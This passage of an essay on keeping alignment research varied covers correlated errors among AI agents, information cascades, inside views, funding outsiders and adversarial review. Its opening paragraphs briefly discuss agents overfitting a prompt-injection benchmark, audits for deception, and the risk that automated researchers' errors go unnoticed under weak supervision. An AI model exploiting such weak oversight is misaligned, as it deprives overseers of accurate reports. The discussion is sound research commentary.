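With an error correlation of ρ = 0.5, nine agents are only as accurate as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more agents can never make the team more accurate than two independent ones. Entropy would not reveal the problem, because nine agents could work in nine different families of methods and all rely on the same faulty labels.

A reliable score can expose some of these errors, and nearly all the tasks in these experiments had one. The agents could check an idea within hours and did not have to agree beforehand on which idea was best. But a score can also mislead a whole team. When Chen and colleagues had a team optimize for just one benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model is reading), the winning method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0 percent and minus 11.9 percent on two others that the team had not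 used. A wider range of ideas might not have prevented this, because every idea would have faced the same test. Separate tests would have given the team independent evidence.

In audits for deception, the method with the highest benchmark score was no safer than one from the middle of the leaderboard, so small differences between team arrangements may matter less for safety than the scores suggest. Wen and colleagues also tried one of their agents' better methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

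Many alignment questions have no such score. Chen and colleagues chose problems with benchmarks partly because of an argument by Bowkis and colleagues in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). As Chen and colleagues summarize it, an automated researcher can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgment lets its errors go undetected. Isolated copies could make such errors harder to catch. If nine agents reach the same conclusion without communicating, a reviewer might count that as nine confirmations, when the agents may all be wrong for the same reason.

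## Forming a view before reading the consensus

Nine researchers who agree may not provide nine independent confirmations, and the same is true of nine AI agents. When a researcher says that an agenda looks promising, she may be reporting her own assessment or repeating colleagues who were themselves repeating someone else. To keep the two distinct, alignment researchers try to form their own views and to say which of their beliefs they took from other people.

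### Why form an inside view?

Nanda gives four reasons for forming inside views. He cares most about motivation, since he finds it hard to work on something he doesn't believe in. His second priority is the quality of the research, which depends on many small daily decisions that a researcher can make well only by understanding why the work matters. He also accepts that the community benefits, because someone who thinks a question through may notice a mistake that better researchers missed, but he would put at most 5 percent of his effort into this. He mostly doubts that forming inside views leads to truer beliefs, because he says it is easy to find people who are smarter and have thought about a problem for longer, and to believe what they believe, especially after averaging several of their views.

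Of the benefits of forming a view first, only the benefit to the community has much to do with engineered independence. The benefits to motivation and research quality would matter just as much in a field that was in no danger of agreeing too early, so a network model can't provide evidence for or against them.

The practice also has a drawback. As a student, Nanda took the advice to mean that he had to decide for himself, before graduating, whether AI safety was a real problem and which agenda was best. The anxiety nearly made him give up on the field. He later called a view free of all deference "wildly impractical". Someone who deferred to nobody would need to understand hardware, economics, deep learning, finance and international politics to predict when human-level AI will arrive, and Nanda guesses that nobody is close to being an expert in all of them. He would rather meet a newcomer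 who can explain in detail what five leading researchers think, and why, than one with confident opinions and a vague picture of everyone else's. He learns researchers' views by questioning them and paraphrasing their answers until they accept his summary.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thinks the point of an inside view is to do better research, whether or not it makes a person's beliefs more accurate. In his example, Bob asks an expert, Alice, what to work on, and she answers "robustness of neural networks". Her answer summarizes a detailed picture that Bob doesn't have. He might have a 1 percent chance of making useful progress on robustness, but a 50 percent chance on another topic he came to through his own thinking. Robustness would have to be more than 50 times as valuable to be the better choice for him, even if Alice is more likely to be right about which topic matters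 more.

The two also disagree about how people form such views. Nanda says they grow out of doing research and talking to people, and warns against hiding away to think. Shah did more or less that. He describes locking himself in his room for months to think about safety, and believes his research in that period contributed little because nobody can run experiments on an AI system that doesn't exist yet. But he also read many papers and posts and talked with other junior graduate students, so he, like Nanda, knew what others thought when he formed his views.

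Another participant in their debate comes closer to recommending that people think about a problem before reading others' answers. He quotes a scientist's advice to understand the problem clearly, then refuse to look at any answers until you have thought it through. On this view, people have new ideas when they know a different set of facts from everyone else. This is an argument for more varied ideas that would hold even if the consensus were correct.

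### Independent impressions

Michael Aird (2021), in *Independent impressions*, describes a way to benefit from other people's judgment without hiding one's own. An independent impression is what a person would believe if they gave no weight to whether others agree, though it can still reflect their arguments. An all-things-considered belief also takes into account whether others agree. Aird tries to keep track of both, say which one he is reporting, and base decisions on his all-things-considered beliefs.

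For example, his impression was that a permanent dystopia might be more likely than human extinction. Few people who had studied such risks seemed to agree, so he moved his overall belief toward theirs and used that belief to guide his career. He still thought he should sometimes state his impression, because otherwise his community might become too uniform and too certain. Nanda also distinguishes impressions from overall beliefs, and makes big decisions largely by deferring to others.

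The two beliefs are hard to separate in practice. *Independent impression*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the idea to a 2008 blog discussion and records an early objection from the economist Robin Hanson. If one person has just looked something up in an encyclopedia and another vaguely remembers doing so years ago, it isn't clear which of them has an independent impression. A reader of Aird's post wondered whether other people's opinions would gradually influence the impression without the person noticing. Another reader suggested that people who contribute mainly by sharing opinions should make a habit of focusing mostly on evidence and partly ignoring testimony. Their beliefs would then be a worse guide to their own decisions but more useful to everyone else.

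*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* recommends a less demanding practice. A person with no independent view can say so and name the person they are following.

### How a cascade forms

Nanda and Aird both want to prevent information cascades, in which people set aside their own evidence because the opinions they have heard from others outweigh it. In Nanda's example, he works on something because Alice thinks it matters. Alice's opinion alone would not convince Bob, but he is persuaded when he sees that both she and Nanda believe it. Charlie then sees three people who believe it, although Alice may be the only one who has examined the question.

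*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews thirty years of work on this problem. In its simplest model, a cascade can begin even when everyone has evidence and is reasoning correctly.

Suppose 25 researchers must judge whether an agenda is promising. It is, but they start at even odds. Each has privately seen a piece of evidence, or signal, that is right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. They announce yes or no in turn, each hearing the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them. Anyone who finds yes and no equally likely follows their own signal.

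1. The first researcher announces her own signal.
2. The second also announces his own. If it conflicts with the first verdict, the two cancel out and he follows his own.
3. The third can tell what both of them saw. If both said no and her own signal says yes, she has two signals against one. Her credence that the agenda is promising is 0.3, so she says no.
4. The fourth knows that the third would have said no whatever her signal was, so her verdict tells him nothing. He is in the position she was in, and he says no too, as does everyone after him.

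If the first two researchers disagree, their verdicts cancel and the third is in the same position as the first. The first matching pair therefore decides the outcome. Both members of a pair are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the group settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.16. A majority of the 25 signals would be wrong only about 2 percent of the time, but most of those signals are never revealed.

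The agreement of the other 23 is also misleading. Only the first two "no" verdicts carry information, and they justify odds of about 5.4 to 1 against the agenda. An outsider who treated all 25 as independent would put the odds at more than a billion to one.

Small changes to the rules make the group do worse. If people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced, the group reaches the wrong outcome about 25 percent of the time, according to the formula in Bikhchandani and colleagues, because the second speaker's verdict no longer reveals that speaker's evidence. If everybody knows that the first speaker's evidence is slightly better, say 71 percent reliable, everyone from the second speaker on follows her, and the outcome depends on her evidence alone.

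| How the verdict is reached | Chance that it is wrong |
|---|---|
| One researcher decides alone | 30% |
| Verdicts in turn, slightly better-informed researcher first | 29% |
| Verdicts in turn, coin toss when balanced | 25% |
| Verdicts in turn, own signal when balanced | 16% |
| All 25 state their signals, and the majority decides | 2% |

Some courts avoid letting a respected member go first. Bikhchandani and colleagues report that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and that US Navy courts use a similar order. An alignment team could likewise ask its newest members to speak first. Letting people speak when they feel ready would not work as well, because in one of the models under review, everyone waits for the best-informed person to act and then immediately copies them. Collecting written views by a common deadline avoids this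 problem.

### Cascades in the laboratory

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) had people guess in turn which of two urns the experimenters were drawing from. Each person saw a private draw, heard the earlier guesses, and earned money for a correct answer. Cascades formed in most rounds where the early guesses leaned the same way.

According to Zollman's survey, later experiments largely confirmed that groups waste information in this way, but individuals don't reason quite as the model assumes. Some ignore the earlier guesses and follow their own draw, which gives useful evidence to the people after them. Subjects also pay for private information more often than they should. Both tendencies make real groups somewhat more independent than the model's agents. But people fail to notice that guesses made late in a cascade carry no information, so they count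 the same evidence again and become harder to persuade. In one experiment, cascades did not always break even when some people received private evidence strong enough to justify breaking them.

Researchers also disagree about why people follow one another. Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein (2005), in *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested 227 people and concluded that fewer than 10 percent could make the deductions that cascade theory requires. If so, conformity in these groups may come from simpler habits. That makes it risky to rely on researchers to work out which colleagues have examined the evidence, and strengthens the case for having each researcher say whether they have.

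### What breaks a cascade

The cascade model supports stating a first view before hearing anyone else's. If the 25 researchers write down their signals and then compare them, they reach the 2 percent error rate, and all of them can act on the combined verdict. Aird's norm gives the same result even if they speak in turn, as long as they can still report what their own evidence suggested.

The model does not show that thinking before reading helps by itself. If each researcher studies the question alone for an hour, hears the earlier verdicts, and then announces only a final answer, the group still goes wrong 16 percent of the time. Every researcher in the original example already had a private view, but cascades formed because later speakers never learned what it was. Writing down a view without sharing it may improve a researcher's own thinking, but it does not stop a cascade.

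Reading the consensus late can help if reading it early would keep a researcher from gathering her own evidence. In the basic model, everyone gets a signal without effort, but assessing a research agenda can take weeks. Once two people have rejected an agenda, the third will reject it whatever she finds, so she has no selfish reason to investigate. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that if getting private information takes even a little effort, people eventually stop acquiring it. Someone who hasn't heard the consensus still has a reason to do the work, but others benefit only if she then reports what she found.

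How much other researchers benefit from a researcher's independent view depends on how good her evidence is. If beginners are right only 55 percent of the time, a majority of 25 beginners judging independently is wrong about 31 percent of the time, slightly more often than one researcher who is right 70 percent of the time. Nanda's 5 percent limit therefore looks sensible for a newcomer.

Publishing the evidence behind a verdict also breaks a cascade, and it doesn't require anyone to think in isolation. If each speaker in the example had also revealed her signal, the last would have known all 25 signals. In the bandit model behind the Zollman effect, sharing results can do harm because it changes which experiments people run next. In the cascade model, everyone gets a signal whatever the others say, so sharing more evidence can only help. A field worried about cascades should therefore ask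 people to explain their verdicts, and has no reason to stop them from sharing data.

Researchers can't always explain a verdict, though, especially one based on years of experience. Giving a credence instead of a yes or no would help. After two "no" verdicts, a researcher with a yes signal would report 30 percent and one with a no signal would report 7 percent, so listeners could work out which signal each had seen. But they would need to know whom each researcher had heard beforehand, and nobody keeps track of that in a field where people talk all the time. If researchers reported their independent impressions instead, listeners wouldn't have to work this out.

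Researchers achieve less by saying whom they defer to. If the third researcher explains that she is only following the first two, the fourth knows not to count her view as further evidence. The group will still be wrong 16 percent of the time, but its members will know that their agreement rests on two people's evidence, so they should be more willing to change their minds. In the example, one public test as reliable as a single researcher's signal would be enough to make the next speaker's own evidence count again.

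Not everyone has to report an impression. In *How fragile are information cascades?*, Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017) studied groups in which some people, called revealers, ignore everyone else and act on their own signal. The others don't know who the revealers are, but can still learn from verdicts that go against the trend. In a long sequence, the best probability of being a revealer for the person in position t is proportional to 1/t. If signals are right 70 percent of the time, the formula gives about 24/t, so roughly the first two dozen people would all follow their own evidence, then about a quarter of those around position 100 and about 2 percent of those around position 1,000. The formula describes the long run, so the early figures are only a guide, but they suggest that independence matters most while a question is new.

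A revealer acts on weak evidence and is wrong 30 percent of the time. Someone who states her impression and then acts on her overall belief gives the group the same information without making those mistakes.

### When people need to hear the verdict

A norm of reporting only evidence, and never which theory one favors, could leave some people holding an outdated theory. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated 24 agents choosing between the phlogiston and oxygen theories of combustion. The phlogiston theory says burning materials release a substance called phlogiston, so they should lose mass. In the simulation they did so for 80 rounds, then began to gain mass, as the oxygen theory predicts. Four agents saw the new evidence clearly, and the other twenty saw it only faintly.

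The agents could tell one another what each theory predicted, how strongly they supported each theory, both, or neither. The twenty poorly informed agents fully adopted the oxygen theory within the 600 rounds only when agents shared their support. When agents shared only predictions, the poorly informed agents made slightly better forecasts but moved toward the oxygen theory even more slowly than when agents shared nothing.

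A newcomer to alignment could follow Nanda's advice, learn exactly what five researchers' theories imply, and still not know which to adopt. The result is therefore a reason to report a verdict along with an independent impression, as Aird recommends. But the well-informed agents in this simulation were right. If they had been wrong, their stated support would presumably have spread the error in the same way. The modelers also supplied both theories in advance, and the agents could not choose their own experiments.

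### Thinking alone with the same books

The 2 percent error rate assumes that the researchers' signals are independent. People can form their views alone and still make the same mistakes, as isolated copies of one AI model can. Nanda took a standard introductory course, AGI Fundamentals, on his way into the field. If a course like this leaves out an important objection, 25 graduates who each spend an hour with a blank document may all fail to think of it.

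Suppose that each of the 25 researchers has a one-half chance of taking their signal from a single common source, and otherwise gets a signal of their own. The common source is also right 70 percent of the time. When it is wrong, the majority usually is too, so the majority is wrong about 28 percent of the time even though no one has heard anyone else's opinion. That is hardly better than asking one researcher, and worse than the original cascade. If each researcher has only a one-quarter chance of relying on the common source, the majority is still wrong about 12 percent of the time.

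Real views may overlap at least this much. In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong answered a survey about whom they defer to on when advanced AI will arrive. They most often named themselves and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra. Cotra may also have influenced the people who answered "myself". One forum user, discussing the results, admitted that even views that seemed personal owed a great deal to dates given by Cotra and another forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo. Respondents chose to take part, so we can't tell from the survey how common deference is in the field.

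To form independent views, researchers need different evidence, for example from different courses, other disciplines or experiments of their own. Waiting to read colleagues' conclusions doesn't provide that. Recording what each person had read before forming a view would at least show how many separate sources are behind an apparent agreement.

### Agreeing on beliefs, differing in work

If the 25 researchers state their impressions, combine them correctly and all act on the well-supported conclusion they reach, they all join the same agenda. If each instead acts on their own impression, on average 17 or 18 join the better agenda and 7 or 8 keep testing the alternative. Nakajima's searchers did better with their private clues for the same reason.

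A commenter on *Independent impressions* argued that if everyone let their own impressions guide their careers, the spread of work across the community would roughly match the spread of its members' judgments. Too many people may prepare for the single most likely scenario if they all act on a similar overall belief. The commenter added that people understand their own reasons better than borrowed ones, and may find the resulting work more motivating.

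Aird agreed about motivation and understanding but not about the spread of work. Suppose Alice's impression favors topic X and Bob's favors topic Y, but Alice is much better suited to Y. If they respect each other's judgment, they may both prefer that Alice take Y and Bob take X. A community in which everyone worked on whatever seemed most important to them, regardless of skill, would use its members' skills poorly, as would an economy run that way. Aird suggested that people track the uncertainty in their shared belief and divide their work among the possibilities, as an investor divides money across a portfolio.

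The commenter replied that to build a portfolio, people also need to know what everyone else is already working on, which a researcher choosing alone seldom does. The commenter therefore suggested deferring when there is an incentive to, such as a paid job, because whoever offers the job may be able to see that too few people are doing the work.

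## Funding researchers outside the main groups

Researchers can benefit from an experiment without running it, so each has a reason to leave a neglected agenda to someone else. A funder can change this by paying one of them to test the agenda.

Suppose a researcher must give up one unit of whatever she values to test the agenda. It has a 10 percent chance of working, and if it works, she and nine colleagues each gain four units. Her own expected gain is only 0.4 units, so she stays with a popular agenda, and the other nine do the same. Yet if one of them gave up that unit to test it, the ten together would gain four units on average. A grant worth slightly more than 0.6 units would change her mind. A prize for success would have to be worth more than six units, because she would win it only one time in ten, and someone who needs a salary may not be able to take that gamble.

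In a model by Thoma, explorers always find fewer significant results than the colleagues who cooperate with them, so this division of labor is unlikely to arise without special incentives. Thoma suggests an extra personal reward for novel results.

In laboratory experiments, people also seem to leave exploration to others. Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, gave groups a bandit problem in which everyone benefits from what anyone learns, and the subjects behaved like free riders. The researchers also observed "lonely pioneers", presumably people who experimented while others waited, so some exploration happens even when nobody pays for it.

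### Paying people to explore

In *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016) used simulations to challenge the idea that science works best when institutions leave scientists alone. Each of their eight agents tracks the average payoff it has seen from each of two options. It usually picks the one with the better average, but with probability ε it tries the other. As Rosenstock and colleagues describe the model, the worse option always yields zero, and the better one yields 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 9.

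Payoffs this noisy can easily mislead the agents. In Rosenstock's runs, each agent used its chosen option 50 times a round, and the better option's average payoff over 50 uses falls below zero about 22 percent of the time. If the early averages are that low and nobody explores, everyone uses the worthless option from then on.

With ε at 5 percent, at least one of the eight agents tries the abandoned option in about a third of rounds. That agent expects to do worse by trying it, while those who see its results learn from them without having to try the option themselves. Kummerfeld and Zollman therefore argue that scientists left to themselves explore too little, and that encouraging unpopular, risky science would sometimes improve results.

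Exploration may not help much when the better option is easy to recognize, because explorers then have little to correct. It also uses up effort. Agents that spend 35 percent of their tries exploring an option that yields nothing can't average more than 0.65 per try, even once they know which option is better.

A funder can limit this waste by paying one researcher to explore and ending the funding when the answer is clear. If she spends 40 percent of her time exploring, she does as much of it as eight agents who each explore 5 percent of the time.

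The model fairly directly supports funding exploration, but it gives no reason to isolate the explorers. When its agents explored a lot, they earned more if they could see everyone's results. Random exploration made Nakajima's searchers less successful, but they were already looking in different places.

### Methods that work alone and fail in groups

*The Independence Thesis*, by Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, proves that a method can succeed for a lone researcher but fail for a group, or the reverse. A method here is a rule for choosing the next experiment based on the results so far. It succeeds if the probability of choosing a best option approaches one as research continues.

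Under one rule that can fail in groups, a researcher usually tests the theory with the best record, but at step n she picks a theory at random with probability 1/n^(x/y), where x is the number of experiments she has seen and y is the number she has run herself. If she works alone, x equals y and the probability is 1/n, which falls slowly enough that she never stops exploring. She can expect about 6.5 random picks from step 2 through step 1,000, and the expected total keeps growing without limit.

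In a group of four who share everything, x/y is 4, so after the first step the four together can expect to make only about a third of one random pick, however long they continue. Although no one is selfish, each member explores less as evidence accumulates, including evidence from the others, and the group may settle permanently on a worse theory.

In the opposite case, each researcher has a favorite theory, which she tests with probability 1/n. Otherwise she tests the theory with the best record. A researcher working alone can get stuck on a mediocre favorite that happened to do well at first. But if every theory is somebody's favorite, someone will always keep testing the best one. The results spread from neighbor to neighbor until everyone prefers that theory or another just as good.

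This proof is the closest thing to a formal case for funding outsiders, since a funder can look for an agenda that has no champion and pay someone to champion it. The proof assumes that a chain of contacts connects all the researchers, so a champion doesn't help if nobody reads their results. It also assumes that the list of options is fixed and that experiments eventually reveal the best one, but it doesn't establish how long that takes.

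Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also studied methods that succeed whatever a researcher's colleagues do. A group whose members all use such methods will succeed too, but some methods that work well alone can fail because of what colleagues do. A reinforcement learner, for example, adds up the payoffs it has seen from each option and chooses between options in proportion to the totals. If the better option pays 0.6 and the worse one 0.4, a single neighbor who always uses the worse one will eventually draw the learner to it, because the neighbor's payoffs keep adding to that option's total. A newcomer to alignment who counts each agenda's successes without dividing by the number of people working on it would make the same mistake and tend to overlook small agendas.

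### Refine

In 2022 the London company Conjecture ran Refine, a three-month incubator meant to produce researchers with radically new agendas for conceptual alignment (work on what the problem is and what would solve it). Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) argues that most programs pair newcomers with established researchers, who pass on their own way of seeing the problem. Newcomers who avoid this by working alone, it adds, get almost no feedback. Refine gave its five participants a stipend and a mentor, the organizer Adam Shimi, a generalist who was supposed to find the strengths and flaws of any approach without steering participants toward one. They spent two weeks studying the philosophy of science and ways of thinking about alignment, then ten weeks proposing, discussing and revising ideas.

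Shimi wrote in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) that none of the five participants had met the target. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help build the field, and one wanted more training first. Still, the five published about 25 posts between them, and all said they would highly recommend the program.

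Shimi thought recruitment was partly to blame. He had advertised on effective altruist and rationalist websites and chat groups, which attracted people who were alike in many ways and made it very unlikely that a linguist or sociologist would apply. Refine may also have made the participants more alike. They were to read posts by five established researchers before the program began. They all had the same mentor, and much of the mentoring consisted of discussing two concepts from Shimi's research.

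Conjecture planned no further cohorts, but five people are too few to judge the idea by. Even if each participant had a 45 percent chance of success, all five would fail about one time in twenty. Shimi was also writing only a few weeks after the cohort finished, and three months is a short time to develop a new agenda.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, launched a much larger effort, the Alignment Project, in July 2025. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries, 101 of them shortlisted, and 60 awards. AISI's *The Alignment Project* puts the total at over £27 million for more than 60 projects, with grants from £50,000 to £1 million.

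The recipients include economists at Yale and MIT who will apply the theory of incentives to controlling AI systems. They have knowledge that few alignment researchers have, or in Nakajima's terms, their own clues. Refine's advertising failed to attract people who differed in this way.

The selection process may still favor conventional proposals. UK AISI's *How to apply* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. Suppose reviewers marked each out of ten and added up the marks. A conventional proposal with a 5 for innovation and an 8 for each of the others would score 37, while a radical one with a 10 for innovation and a 6 for each of the others would score 34.

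Shortlisted applicants also spend four weeks revising their proposals with a research sponsor. AISI normally pays grantees monthly in arrears, provided they report on milestones. The sponsor gives feedback that outsiders often lack, and the reporting requirement helps protect public money. But a sponsor may steer a proposal toward what AISI's researchers already find promising, and milestones suit projects whose progress is easy to predict.

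About a fifth of the money came from OpenAI, which announced its $7.5 million grant in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. The company argues that the field needs "uncorrelated" outside work in case today's dominant methods don't scale as expected. It says its grant does not influence how projects are selected, but AISI's rules let each funder in the coalition score applications by its own criteria.

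When the UK government announced the first awards in February 2026, AISI said another round would open that summer. AISI has since written on the project's website that it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

AISI's default grant length is one year, which may be too short for an unpopular agenda. Suppose a sound agenda has a 10 percent chance each year of producing a convincing result. Funding five such agendas for one year each would produce an average of 0.5 convincing results, while funding one agenda for five years would have a 41 percent chance of producing one, so spreading the money does slightly better. But if each agenda first needs two years of groundwork, the one-year grants would produce no results, while the five-year grant would still have a 27 percent chance of producing one.

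### Independent of whom?

A researcher can be independent of an employer, of a funder, or of the field's discussions. Most grants provide only the first kind of independence. A Refine participant had no boss at an AI lab, but lived on money from the Long-Term Future Fund, an established funder in the field, and expected well-known alignment researchers to judge the results. An economist with an Alignment Project grant works at a university with colleagues who have never heard of the field's forums, but takes money from a coalition that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

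Independence from funders is hard to achieve because a few of them provide so much of the money. One version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving grants, lists about $400 million in donations to AI safety from Coefficient Giving in 2025 and about $60 million from Longview Philanthropy. The estimates for 2026 are $1 billion and $350 million, plus $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025. Many of these figures are guesses. Transformer counted only $205 million from Coefficient Giving since January 2024, perhaps because it included different grants. If the bulletin's estimates are roughly right, Coefficient Giving gave nearly seven times as much as Longview in 2025 and will give about three times as much in 2026.

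Adding funders does not necessarily make funding decisions more independent. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* points out that Coefficient Giving has given away about $1 billion on GiveWell's advice, so GiveWell is less of a counterweight to it in global health than it looks. Similarly, a nonprofit can have several backers and still depend on the field's usual sources. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and a fund supported by an association of AI companies among FAR.AI's principal supporters.

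Funders may also run short of money at the same time. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that the donors Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have much of their wealth tied to AI. If so, a crash in the value of AI companies could cut grants from several sources at once, including grants to the companies' critics.

Few funded researchers are independent of the field's discussions, and those who want feedback have a strong reason to join in. Zollman's simulations of sparse networks are therefore of little use for judging what these grants achieve. The free-riding argument still applies, because it requires only that someone keep testing an option after others have given up on it. A researcher with a five-year grant can do this even if she reads every forum post, while one who reads none may have to stop if she needs the same funders to renew her grant next year.

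### Feedback, computing power and new frameworks

Critics of independent research have practical objections. Conjecture described how newcomers who don't know any established researchers struggle to get feedback, which makes it hard to stay motivated or to tell whether their work is relevant. Mentoring would help, but it also passes on assumptions. A funder could compromise by introducing a mentor only after a researcher has written a first version of an agenda, or by using mentors from several rival schools.

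OpenAI adds that independent researchers often find it difficult to do work that requires frontier models and a lot of computing power. This matters much less for a mathematical theory of agency than for experiments on training large models. AISI can provide computing credits, and some companies offer them too. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models. Credits from a company let outsiders test more, but only on the models and tools it supports.

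A deeper objection is that the field may not need more frameworks. Shimi came to doubt Refine's goal for a related reason. He thought that creating new researchers and directions left the next generation the harder job of working out what solving alignment requires. He preferred to work on that himself because he believed he had a promising approach.

If hardly anyone has tried combining existing agendas, a funder might also learn more by paying people to do that than by funding a new agenda. Ten agendas can be paired in 45 ways, and an eleventh adds ten more pairs. Derex and Boyd's players made their biggest advance by joining two lines of work, and the isolated AI agents in Gao's experiment found different improvements that nobody combined.

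The reply is that combining agendas cannot fix an error they all share. Conjecture argued in 2022 that no existing approach looked like a full solution, and that difficult discoveries often come from many partial views that somebody later unifies. That would require both new frameworks and people to combine them. Some parts of the field may also be neglected. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field's research directions, reports that work on foundations and strategy fell from 67 percent of notable events in 2005–2013 to 6 percent in 2024–2026. But the field grew much larger over that time, so the amount of such work may not have fallen, and researchers may have had good reasons to move to experiments.

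### Evidence on outcomes

There is very little evidence that funding outsiders has improved alignment research. Refine's results cover five people and rely on the organizer's own assessment. Most Alignment Project teams have had their grants for less than a year. *AFFINE*, the organizers' retrospective on a later retreat for finding new ways to frame the problem, came out one month after the retreat ended, too early to know whether any of the ideas will last.

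AISI could compare the 60 teams it funded from the Alignment Project's shortlist with the 41 or so it turned down, and see which of them develop methods that other researchers adopt. The comparison would be rough, because reviewers presumably chose the stronger proposals, some rejected teams will find money elsewhere, and the numbers are small. If 20 percent of the funded teams and 10 percent of the others succeeded, chance alone could produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in six. A lottery among proposals that reviewers rated about equally would remove the bias from reviewers' choices, and repeating it over several rounds would increase the sample size.

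Counting successes would still not show whether the grants had made the field more varied. To find out, funders would need to record what all applicants, funded or not, worked on before and after applying. Some of the funded economists might have studied AI anyway, and some of the rejected applicants may have given up an unusual idea and joined a popular agenda.

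## Structured criticism of research agendas

A long grant can keep an unpopular research agenda going, but somebody still has to find out whether it is any good. Structured adversarial review does this by bringing critics and supporters into closer contact. It can still preserve independence if each critic reaches a verdict before hearing the others' and nobody has to agree at the end.

### What a critic can add or destroy

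A critic who reports what her own evidence suggests can break a cascade and expose a weak but popular agenda. Listeners learn nothing from the verdict of a devil's advocate who will object whatever he finds, just as they learn nothing from the verdicts of researchers late in a cascade. Only his arguments can help, and they may help less than a real opponent's. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, found that someone who truly disagreed stimulated a group's thinking more than someone playing the part. A review should therefore recruit people who already doubt the agenda.

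The same review can end a young agenda before anyone has tested it. Suppose a funder reviews 20 new agendas, 2 of which are sound. New work is hard to judge, so the reviewers reject 70 percent of the unsound agendas but also 50 percent of the sound ones. On average, the funder avoids paying for 12 or 13 unsound agendas and loses one of the two sound ones. If the funder waits two years, the reviewers might reject 80 percent of the unsound agendas and only 10 percent of the sound ones, but the funder will have paid for two years of work on all 20. An early review does less damage if the funder uses it to tell researchers which objections to answer and decides on funding later.

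### Objections and answers

Borg and colleagues' 2019 argument-based model, in which well-connected communities did better, had earlier versions that bear more directly on criticism. The first, *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry* (Borg, Frey and colleagues, 2016), compared two kinds of agent. "Reliable" agents tell their contacts everything they have recently found, including objections to their own theory, while "deceptive" agents withhold those objections. The value of contact depends on which kind of agent is talking, since a deceptive agent's contacts never hear what is wrong with her theory.

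In a small example, agendas A and B each rest on ten arguments. Critics could object to five of A's arguments, and A's supporters could eventually answer every objection. B has only three flaws, but nobody can repair them. The table counts defended arguments, meaning those with no unanswered objection.

| Situation | A's defended arguments | B's defended arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Critics review only A, whose supporters have answered one objection | 6 | 10 |
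| Critics review both agendas at this stage | 6 | 7 |
| Critics review both, and supporters have time to answer | 10 | 7 |
| A answers everything, but B's supporters hide its flaws | 10 | 10 |

In the first two rows, anyone counting defended arguments would choose the worse agenda, even though every objection to A was fair to raise. A funder who reviews only unfashionable agendas will therefore tend to make fashionable ones look better than they are.

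Giving every agenda time to answer also has a drawback. In a later version of the model, described in *Examining network effects in an argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry*, Borg, Frey and colleagues let some agents stay with an argument under attack while they looked for a defense. This seemed to protect the worse theories along with the best one, and the community did worse overall. More connected communities tended to do better in this version, provided agents spent a reasonable share of their time on research rather than communication. *Epistemic Effects of Scientific Interaction* (Borg, Frey and colleagues, 2018) again uses exchanges of arguments to check how robust the earlier findings about networks are.

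Supporters can cause trouble without hiding objections if they judge arguments for their own side too generously, which psychologists call myside bias. De Tarlé, Michelini and colleagues (2024) added this bias to an argument-based model in *An agent-based model of myside bias in scientific debates*, and biased communities found the better theory less often. Gabriel and O'Connor found that moderate confirmation bias helped in the bandit model, so the effect of bias seems to depend on whether agents exchange trial results or arguments. In the argument-based model, bias did less harm when a common filter removed weak arguments, and when each side started with the same number of agents. A review could copy both conditions by having the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a serious objection and by giving each side the same number of people. An unpopular agenda might need help filling its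 side, because it may have too few supporters.

### Open Philanthropy and MIRI

One of the clearest real cases began in 2016, when Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to MIRI and asked outside academics and its own technical advisors to review three of MIRI's recent papers. The papers were on agent foundations, a mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and decide. Open Philanthropy later published the reviews without the reviewers' names. It thought the papers were comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Despite strong reservations, it gave MIRI $500,000.

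In September 2016, MIRI released a paper on logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The next year, a highly regarded machine learning researcher reviewed it very favorably, and Open Philanthropy cited that review as a reason for a new grant of $3.75 million over three years. Most of its advisors were still skeptical, but Open Philanthropy now saw a stronger case that MIRI's work might turn out to be extremely valuable, given how different it was from other safety research.

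A funder that had followed the first reviews strictly would have stopped funding MIRI just as its best-received paper appeared. The reviewers may still have been right about the three papers they read. Papers are evidence of how well researchers carry out their work, but an agenda also rests on a claim about what will matter for future AI systems, which reading a proof doesn't settle. The second decision depended heavily on one person's opinion, so it could easily have gone the other way, and the larger grant is not evidence that the agenda was sound.

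### Adversarial collaboration

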